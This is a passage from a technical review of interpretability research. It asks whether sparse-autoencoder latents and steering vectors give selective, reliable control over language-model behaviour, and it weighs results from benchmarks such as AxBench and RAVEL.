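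Some of the older scores in the table are also less certain than they appear. LoRA scored 0.641 on Gemma 2 2B in the original comparison but 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026). A method's score can depend a lot on how carefully it is trained. The prompting score is stable, since a rerun in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gave 1.079.

### Better labels

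A latent can also seem to steer badly because its label is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by replacing labels written by language models with labels from people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of tokens on which the latent was active. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a low threshold on the output score.

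On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as the LoRA baseline. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the remaining criteria measure only how well a latent detects a topic. This is the best evidence for premise 3 among these experiments, since latents chosen for detection could also be used to produce the topic.

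However, the test was favourable. It used only the best matches, for fairly common topics, with a separate steering strength for each latent. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the AxBench labels, so the topics were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their selection method partly on steering results at layer 32, but it also worked at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning.

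These results may look so different from those of Arad and colleagues because the concepts are of a different kind. Detecting a topic such as baseball is almost the same task as predicting what comes next, since a text about baseball is likely to stay on that subject. This is not true of a single word such as "primary", which rarely follows itself.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they tested how well each latent's description predicted its activity. They scored steering by applying the AxBench procedure to 100 latents from each SAE.

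They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, so the scores ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order. The correlation was strongest in SAEs with about 50 latents active per token, where $\tau$ was 0.54. It was slightly negative in SAEs with 520 or more, though those two results could easily be chance. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering.

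Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly affect the model's confidence. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They amplified each latent and favoured those that changed $C_k$ the most in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. Depending on the model, the new scores were 13% to 41% higher than those from selecting by output score. Part of this improvement may be a selection effect, because they tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

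The paper reports that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanished after selection, with a $\tau$ of −0.069. But this $\tau$ measures how interpretability correlates with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's score, not with the score of the selected latents. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.25 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 150% for the first. If interpretability is correlated with the starting score but not with the percentage gain, it may well still be correlated with the final score.

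So the vanishing correlation probably reflects the metric more than the latents. The original correlation of 0.298 does support the weaker claim that interpretability is a poor guide to steering. But it compares averages of whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better. There could still be a real conflict between interpretability and steering. Latents that drive the output may fire in contexts that have little in common except what comes next, which would make them hard to describe from the texts that activate them.

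### Predicting effects from activations

Researchers often choose latents by a discovery score, such as the correlation between a latent's activity and the behaviour they want to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores generally can't determine the effect of an intervention.

Two models can give the same outputs for every activation that ordinary text produces, but respond differently when an activation is pushed in a direction that ordinary text never moves it. Every correlation, probe and average difference computed from ordinary text will be the same for both models, so none of them can predict the effect of that push. In Guo and colleagues' simplest example, an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly,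 even though changing that number has no effect on the output.

The model's gradient supplies the missing information. It gives the rate at which the output $F$ would respond to a small change in each number of the activation $h$. For an edit $\Delta$, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For latents chosen by a statistical importance test, the effect predicted from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of the effect predicted from a probe. The results of small steering experiments matched the gradient's prediction almost exactly. When they ablated single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared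 with 17% to 35% for the probe.

The probe's figures look worse than chance because a prediction of no effect counts as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for the many latents that fired only on earlier tokens. A probe that read every token would avoid many of these failures, but Guo and colleagues found that probes using averages over all token positions still overstated the effects.

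The gradient accurately predicted the effect of pushes as large as a latent's maximum activity, but at five times that level its predictions were off by more than half for most latents. It is therefore unreliable for pushes as strong as those in the demonstrations by Templeton and colleagues. The gradient also predicts the effect on one chosen output, such as the probability of the right answer, which may differ from the effect that the latent's label suggests.

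### Labels that hold only at some strengths

A latent's label can be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about itself at different steering strengths.

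Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained such a disclaimer. Weakening the latent lowered the rate, as expected from its label, but strengthening it also lowered the rate, to 34.4% at a moderate level and 0% at a high one. At the moderate level, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an activation regime, the range of activity usual in ordinary text, rather than the direction's effect in general.

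However, much of the steered text was broken. At the moderate steering level, only 12 of 96 answers were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, flagged none of these 96 answers.

The researchers found a cleaner example in Gemma 2 2B. Steering against a similar disclaimer latent reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The drop in disclaimers fits the latent's label, but the label gives no reason to expect the switch to "we".

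It is unclear how common such switches are. A systematic screen of the 50 Qwen latents most closely associated with this style of answer found no other coherent switch, but the text was usually already incoherent at the strengths where one might have appeared. Testing a latent at several strengths is still sensible, because success at one strength is weak evidence of what the latent does at other strengths.

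### SAEs with random parts

If successful steering or editing confirmed that the model uses a latent as a unit, SAEs with random directions should perform badly at these tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by holding parts of an SAE at or near random values while training the rest.

They measured editing with the RAVEL benchmark. To make Gemma 2 2B place Paris in Japan, for example, they used training to select some of the latents, then replaced those latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same.

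| SAE | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | about 0.73, up to 0.78 |
| Random encoder | 0.63 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57–0.62 |

Only the random baseline in the second row matches trained SAEs, although the abstract says that the random baselines do. The directions in that row are not very random, because each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. By comparison, random directions in this space typically overlap by only about 0.02.

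The SAEs with fully random parts did clearly worse, and the scale understates the gap. An edit that changed nothing would score close to 0.5, because it would fail on the target fact and preserve all the others. Above that baseline, random decoder directions scored 0.07 to 0.12 and trained SAEs 0.22 to 0.24. Training therefore helps, but some editing is possible even without meaningful directions. With 73,728 latents to choose from, a trained selection can probably combine random directions into a useful change. A successful edit of this kind therefore doesn't show that any latent in the combination is a feature of the model.

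### Effects through unused pathways

An intervention can also work by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it were active. The third copies the input and determines the output.

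Suppose the output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 3 they are (3, 0, 3), so the outputs are 1 and 3. Now patch the first case by replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that of the second case. The units become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as if the input had changed to 3. This happens because the patch uses information from the first unit, which isn't connected to the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally dormant. The patch therefore makes the direction seem to carry the input to the output, although it doesn't do so in the unpatched model.

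Replacing the first two units completely would expose the illusion, because (3, 0, 1) still gives an output of 1. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends a related test, which removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and checks whether the rest has the same effect.

The same thing happens in language models. In a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites this result and reports that patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8%. This can happen without an unusually large patch, so checking that activations stay at a normal size won't detect it.

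*Whose Effect Is It?* also cites a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Someone who only wants the model to write about a concept can use a dormant pathway if it works reliably. But researchers who steer a latent to confirm its label, as Ronge and colleagues describe, could mistake an effect they created for the model's normal use of the latent.

### Compensation after ablation

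Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making a component that the model uses look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. If a component adds 2 to the right answer's score and later layers restore 1.5 of that after ablation, the measured effect is only 0.5.

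Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation in models of several families and sizes when they ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. One cause is the normalisation step before the final matrix, which rescales the activation to a standard size. Removing a component can make the activation smaller, so this step enlarges everything that remains. Small groups of neurons also contributed.

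These experiments removed heads and layers, but the normalisation step should affect an ablated latent in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something similar with three latents in Qwen3-1.7B related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Pushing against any one of them left recipes and car instructions intact. Pushing against all three together produced text with meaningless placeholders such as "Vc. 100+" in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three latents. The three latents may have overlapping functions, without any later layer repairing the damage. In either case, ablating them one at a time would have suggested that none of them was necessary.

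## Whether steering one concept leaves others unchanged

Premise 4 is that changing the unit for one concept does not affect other concepts. A latent can violate this premise even if it detects its concept perfectly and steering it reliably produces that concept.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues ran the most direct test. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labeled active, past, negative and fantasy. By default the grammar picks the labels independently, so a sentence's domain does not predict its tense. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

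They also made harder training sets in which positive sentiment and science tended to occur together, with correlations of up to 1. The two concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a latent that had merged them would do badly there.

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, a very small open model with 70 million parameters. On each, the researchers compared several SAE designs:

- ReLU SAEs, the standard design.
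- Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents.
- SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences.
- Published SAEs trained on ordinary text.

The latents looked well separated on the reading scores. Most latents predicted one concept, and disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every design. Only completeness was low, because most concepts were spread over many latents. Probes limited to $k$ latents generally stopped improving at about $k = 10$, although with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at $k = 50$. The SSAEs tracked the concepts about equally well regardless of how strongly science and positive sentiment were correlated in training.

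Mueller and colleagues found that steering latents changed many other concepts as well as their own. They had expected steering to be selective. Because each latent seemed to hold only part of a concept, they thought any failures would come from latents that had too little effect on their own concept.

### Steering the same latents

For each value of each concept, such as "past" or "science", they took the latent that correlated with it most and clamped it to five times its maximum. They then read the change in all 11 values from probes on the model's final layer. These are the mean selectivities, with the best single latent in brackets:

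| SAE design | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The score divides the intended effect by the sum of about eight off-target effects, so a latent that moved everything equally would score about 0.125. At the lowest mean in the table, 0.25, the typical side effect is about half the size of the intended effect. It falls to about 15% of the intended effect at the highest mean, 0.84, and to about 10% for the best single latent, which scores 1.29. The latents therefore affect their own concepts more than others, but in most cases the difference is too small to call the control separate.

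Correlations between concepts in the training text can't be the main cause. An SAE trained mostly on cheerful sentences about science might well learn a latent that combines cheerfulness and science, but mean selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

The choice of latent could also explain why steering one concept changes others, because the latent that best detects a concept is often poor at producing it. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen by gradient, which estimates how much each latent affects the probe's reading of the target. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly. Choosing latents that satisfy premise 3 therefore did not make them satisfy premise 4.

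The SSAE results hint at why steering one concept changes others. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where the probes were also applied, whereas the other SAEs are in the middle of the model. If they also steered at the final layer, no later layers could have linked the concepts before the measurement. The mean selectivities were still only 0.29 to 0.50, so the steered directions themselves would have to overlap with the directions that the probes use for other concepts, by far more than random directions would.

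### Additive but not selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, and compared the resulting change with the sum of the changes from steering with each latent alone. The $R^2$ between this sum and the actual change, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE design and model they tested.

Selectivity can still be poor, as in the example of formality and politeness, because each input can affect every output even when a model combines its inputs by simple addition.

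Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms don't interact doesn't establish that they are independent. Their result also counts against explaining the side effects by Claflin's view that shared units mainly compute relations between concepts. If they did, moving two latents together should often have had effects that neither had alone.

The $R^2$ of 1.00 is slightly weaker evidence for additivity than it appears. For the SSAEs, additivity may follow from algebra alone, because a linear probe's output for the sum of two vectors is the sum of its outputs for each. The ReLU and Top-K results are more informative, since half the model's layers come after the intervention. But $R^2$ depends mostly on the largest changes, so small interactions would hardly lower it. The published values also cover only two targets, science and positive sentiment.

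Even if the effects of different latents add, cancelling a side effect with a second latent requires knowing how each effect grows with steering strength, which additivity doesn't determine. Guo and colleagues' gradient-based predictions failed at this strength, so a correction calculated from weak steering might be badly wrong for strong steering.

### How far to trust the selectivity scores

Some aspects of the test make control look worse than it is. The score counts a single shift in tense twice, once as more past and once as less present, and it adds up every off-target value, even when no one would notice the change. All the published selectivities are also for steering at five times the maximum. This makes no difference if effects grow in proportion to strength, but if strong steering disturbs concepts that mild steering doesn't, mild steering would be more selective than the table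 suggests.

The probes are another source of doubt. On ordinary sentences, they were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others, so they did not create the side effects there. But heavily steered activations differ from ordinary ones, and a probe's output can indicate a change in tense that never appears in the text. Mueller and colleagues include a few samples of steered text. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying a box of pencils. With a science latent turned up, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. The second story is more scientific but also sadder, though one sample can't show whether steering made it sadder.

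The test is also too easy in other ways, because it covers only four concepts and its sentences, generated from a grammar, vary far less than real text. Both models are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. The main finding doesn't depend on whether they do, because it is a counterexample. Control was not selective even though the reading scores, apart from completeness, were close to the best possible.

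### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RAVEL, a benchmark that tests separate control on facts instead of style. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with several attributes for each. For a city, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The task is to change one of these and leave the other five as they were.

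As in the edits by Korznikov and colleagues, the researcher replaces the relevant units' values for Paris with their values for Tokyo. Unlike clamping to five times the maximum, this keeps each unit at a level it reaches in ordinary text.

The RAVEL score has two halves. **Cause** is how often the target attribute changes to the new value, and **isolation** is how often the other attributes keep their old values.

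Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) trains a subspace (a set of directions) so that swapping it changes the target attribute. Multi-task DAS also trains it to leave the other attributes alone. These are the results, in percent, for cities that the methods had not seen in training:

| | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation | All six: cause | All six: isolation |
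|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The SAE edit for language hardly ever changed the language, so its isolation score of 91.8% is less impressive than it looks. The SAE edit for country usually worked, but it changed the other attributes more often than not.

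Raising one score tends to lower the other. Swapping more dimensions, for example, generally raised cause and lowered isolation. Multi-task DAS did best overall, but its gain in isolation came with some loss in cause, and it needed examples of everything that had to stay the same. Isolation also varied with depth, rising from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16 for the country subspace that multi-task DAS found.

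### Recent SAE results on RAVEL

SAEs do much better on current versions of the benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on one of Google's standard SAEs, with 65,000 latents, for Gemma 2 2B. The SAE averaged 0.706 overall and 0.676 on cause, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. So the edit failed to change the target about a third of the time, and an attribute that should have stayed the same changed about a quarter of the time.

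Not all of the improvement since 2024 is due to better SAEs. Huang and colleagues picked the latents for an attribute with a classifier, which measures only how well the latents detect that attribute. In the newer version, as Korznikov and colleagues describe it, the choice of latents is trained on the edits. The two versions also use different models. In both, an edit can use many latents, so a good score doesn't show that any one of them is selective.

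Chanin's repeated runs show the same trade-off between cause and isolation. The cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019 across runs, but the overall score had one of only 0.001. Since the overall score is the average of cause and isolation, isolation must have been lower by about the same amount in runs where cause was higher. So the same SAE can give a stronger edit or one that changes other concepts less, depending on the random seed.

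Better dictionaries don't always give cleaner edits. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces both feature splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL score was about the same as an ordinary SAE's. This suggests that repairing premise 2 isn't enough to repair premise 4. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful method, which has no encoder. Overlapping latents compete over several steps to explain each activation, so a latent switches off if another already accounts for the evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, this method scored higher on RAVEL than every SAE in the comparison. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other SAEs levelled off.

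### Side effects and proper consequences

RAVEL counts an error if an edit changes Paris's country to Japan and the model's answer about the language Parisians speak also changes to Japanese. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, makes the underlying assumption explicit. Its causal model of a city has separate variables for country, continent and language, and changing one variable should affect only questions about that variable.

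People would not reason like this. If Paris had always been a Japanese city, it would probably be in Asia and its inhabitants would probably speak Japanese. If Japan annexed Paris tomorrow, the city would stay in Europe and its inhabitants would go on speaking French. "Paris is in Japan" is true in both cases, so it doesn't determine what else should change.

When steering one concept changes another, researchers can establish how the second change came about. It is a proper consequence if it happens because the target concept changed, and a side effect if the intervention causes it by a route that bypasses the target. For example, if a steering vector for country also points slightly towards a language, the resulting shift in language is a side effect. If the model instead computes the language from the country in a later layer, the shift is a proper consequence.

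Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on whether it passes through the target concept, here the country. McGrath and colleagues use a related distinction between an intervention's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other components, but a side effect can take either route. Holding the country fixed while steering would show whether a change passes through it, but this requires clean control of the country, which is what is in doubt. A more practical check is to change the country by other means, such as a prompt that places Paris in Japan, and see what else changes. If steering changes the time zone but the prompt doesn't, steering probably has a side effect.

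The pattern of failures on RAVEL gives some indirect evidence:

Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country entails its continent. When they swapped a subspace that plain DAS had found for any city attribute, the continent tended to change too. This was probably a side effect of an imprecise subspace, even when the attribute was country. Multi-task DAS could largely separate country from continent, which would be unlikely if the model worked out the continent from the country after the point of the swap.

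Even multi-task DAS couldn't separate latitude from longitude. Neither determines the other, so a change in one can't be a proper consequence of changing the other. Both are numbers with the same range of possible answers, and perhaps the model stores them in overlapping ways.

Multi-task DAS also couldn't separate country from language, and here both explanations are plausible. Huang and colleagues call the changes "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects", a term from research on editing facts. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs, so the cause is probably in the model rather than in any one method.

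In the sentences of Mueller and colleagues, a scientific subject doesn't require a particular tense or voice, so the off-target changes look like errors, though some are arguable. Scientific prose often uses the passive, so a model that has learned this might shift towards the passive when it shifts towards science. That would suit someone who wants text that reads like a journal article, but not someone who wants the same sentence on a new subject.

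Counting errors requires deciding in advance what has to stay the same. The method in *CausaLM* (2020) includes this decision, since it makes a representation ignore one chosen set of concepts while preserving another. Some failures can be recognized without this decision. For example, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

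### Forecasting side effects before steering

Duan tested whether we can predict, without steering, which latents will have the fewest side effects. The test used 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan then steered with each latent at a fixed strength of 1 on Wikipedia passages and measured its collateral spread, counting a later latent as disturbed if it changed by more than 0.05.

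The idea behind the predictions is the linear approximation that Guo and colleagues used for a model's output, applied to each latent in a later layer. If $u_j$ is the activity of a later latent $j$, adding $\alpha d$ to the activation $h$ changes it by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(h) \cdot d$$

Latent $j$ moves if $d$ overlaps with the direction it is sensitive to, so collateral spread is large if $d$ overlaps with many such directions. This resembles interference between overlapping features, except that the gradient also depends on the layers in between. This account also fits the combination that Mueller and colleagues found, because the effects of two small pushes would add up no matter how many latents each one moved.

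Calculating all these gradients would take a lot of compute, so Duan used statistics that need less compute and should be related to the gradients. These include how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours (crowding), how strongly it acts on the output scores directly, and how many other latents tend to fire with it. The rank correlation between the prediction and the raw number of latents disturbed was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. A baseline using only how often a latent fires predicted almost nothing in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M.

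Crowding best predicted the number of latents disturbed in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.47, while the direct effect on the output was the best predictor in Pythia-70M and Llama. A forecast therefore has to be fitted separately for each model, which requires first steering a few hundred of its latents.

Duan then ranked latents that had played no part in the fitting and steered the ones with the best and worst forecasts on new texts. The groups had 25 to 32 latents each. The forecast combined low collateral spread with high stability:

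| | Collateral spread: best / worst forecasts | Stability: best / worst forecasts | What held on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.61 / 0.54 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.80 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.17 / 0.21 | Collateral spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.22 / 0.21 | Collateral spread |

The Llama result is the most useful for premise 4. Latents with good forecasts had 26% less collateral spread than those with bad ones, and the two groups affected the output about equally strongly. In Gemma the difference was only 4%, and in GPT-2 small the 13% difference was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many latents, side effects were still predictable, but latents with good forecasts no longer had less collateral spread on new texts.

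This is only a partial answer to Mueller and colleagues, because a latent with fewer side effects than most can still have many. In GPT-2 small, steering with one of the better latents moved about 12 of the monitored latents past the threshold, compared with 15 for the worse ones. The count also includes proper consequences of steering. If steering towards Japan activates a later latent for Tokyo, for example, that is counted as a side effect.

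Choosing the latent that changes a behaviour most easily may mean choosing one with unusually large side effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering latents with many close neighbours took much less strength to change whether a model refuses a request. It suggests this is because steering is never perfectly targeted, so pushing on such a latent presumably moves its neighbours too. In GPT-2 small, steering these latents also disturbed the most other latents.

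## Whether one intervention has the same effect in every context

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many texts. An average can look good even if the intervention does nothing on some texts and has the opposite of the intended effect on others. Such differences would contradict Premise 5, that moving a unit has the same effect in new contexts.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

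In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy. Each multiple-choice question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. For each question, they steered at seven strengths and fitted a line relating strength to the gap between the two answers' scores. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

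The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half of them were negative. Part of the variation had nothing to do with the trait. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the trait was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the training examples can't remove this bias, because the researchers had already randomised whether that answer was A or B.

The steering vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is inconvenient because people often steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

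Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well, so a trait doesn't seem to have one correct direction.

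Two measurements predicted which traits could be steered reliably: how well the activation differences for individual questions agreed in direction, and how cleanly the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering.

These figures count every shift in the wrong direction, however small, so they don't show how often steering made the model change its answer for the worse. If a vector shifts the model in the right direction on half of the questions and in the wrong direction on the other half, it probably never captured the trait, which is a problem with premises 1 and 3 more than with premise 5. Traits where the vector works on most questions but has the opposite effect on the rest are better evidence against premise 5.

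### Why the same push can have different effects

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis on the same data, argues that a single fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. For example, the days of the week form a loop, so the direction from one day to the next depends on the day.

The later layers may also cause the effect to vary, because their response to an intervention can depend on the rest of the input. In the earlier example where politeness was $B = b + ab$, raising $a$ makes the reply more polite if $b$ is positive and less polite if $b$ is negative.

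Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute much of the problem to a small part of the steering vector. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they identified the 15 directions in which a small change to the vector disturbs the output most. Typically, only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length lay along these directions. Steering with that part alone shifted between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, trait and layer. Removing it improved steering in all 25 tests on longer generated text.

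The correction takes little compute and seems to help, but the explanation is less certain. Azizi and colleagues averaged the sensitivity over 12 prompts, and a direction can have high average sensitivity even if its effect is the same for every input. A rate of 53% is also barely worse than the 50% expected by chance.

### Removing one latent in many contexts

The studies above used vectors built from contrasting examples. SAE latents might have more consistent effects if they correspond to units that the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each.

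A latent can have a value-like or a pointer-like role. A **value-like** latent is tied to a piece of information. For example, a latent for Paris could play the same part in a question about France's capital as in a comparison of holiday destinations. A **pointer-like** latent is tied to an operation whose content comes from the prompt. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word does the same job whether the word is "apple" or "car".

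For value-like latents, they took those that a trained selection picked out for changing a city's country in RAVEL. For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks that the model has to solve from the prompt:

- Find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and copy the word that came next.
- Learn that certain trigger words go with a label, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find", and give the label when the triggers appear.
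- Apply a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- Translate a word after seeing a few examples, which also requires knowing the vocabulary.

A latent counted as pointer-like if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and passed a similar test across versions of the prompt. This excluded latents that respond only to particular words.

Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each context $c$, they compared the output scores with and without the latent:

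$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{scores}\left(\hat{x}_c - f_i(x_c)\,d_i\right) - \mathrm{scores}\left(\hat{x}_c\right)$$

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}_c$ instead of the original activation, so the reconstruction error can't cause the difference. The result for each latent is a set of vectors, one per context.

To classify the cloud, they scaled every vector to length 1 and calculated the average cosine between pairs:

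$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos\left(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'}\right)$$

A latent counted as having one consistent direction if $C$ was at least 0.80. Otherwise, the next tests were whether its effects lay on one axis but pointed both ways, formed a few separate groups, or stayed within a small number of dimensions. A cloud of effects that spread over many dimensions was called diffuse. Many clouds met none of these conditions.

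### How few latents have a consistent effect

The table adds up the results for the three SAEs, leaving out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts:

| Shape of the effects | Value-like latents | Pointer-like latents |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| One axis, pointing both ways | 14 | 0 |
| A few separate directions | 12 | 0 |
| A small number of dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
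| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No category fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Of the 10,632 value-like latents, 25 (about 0.2%) had one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues could assign a shape to 80 of the 239 pointer-like latents, and 74 of those 80 were diffuse. The 239 may include repeats, because a latent that passed the test for two tasks counts twice.

About 19% of the value-like latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. The two groups differed less in how often the effects followed a single direction. A researcher might be able to control a value-like latent whose effects stay within a few dimensions by correcting for a few known side effects. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France could favour rival countries in one prompt and change the language in another.

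The selection of the value-like group is loose, though. In one SAE it kept 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they are unlikely to all represent countries. Scaling every effect to length 1 also gives negligible changes as much weight as large ones, so some of the inconsistency may come from latents that have little effect.

The threshold of 0.80 is also strict. When effects are similar in size and there are many contexts, an average cosine of $C$ between pairs corresponds to a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{C}$ with the mean effect, so a latent would need a stability of about 0.89 on Duan's scale to pass. Even the best group of latents in Pythia-70M averaged only 0.88. But the latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 0.2, so most of them would fail a more lenient threshold too. Duan's result also matters because it comes from adding a direction, whereas Hoang and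 colleagues only removed latents, and only where they were already active.

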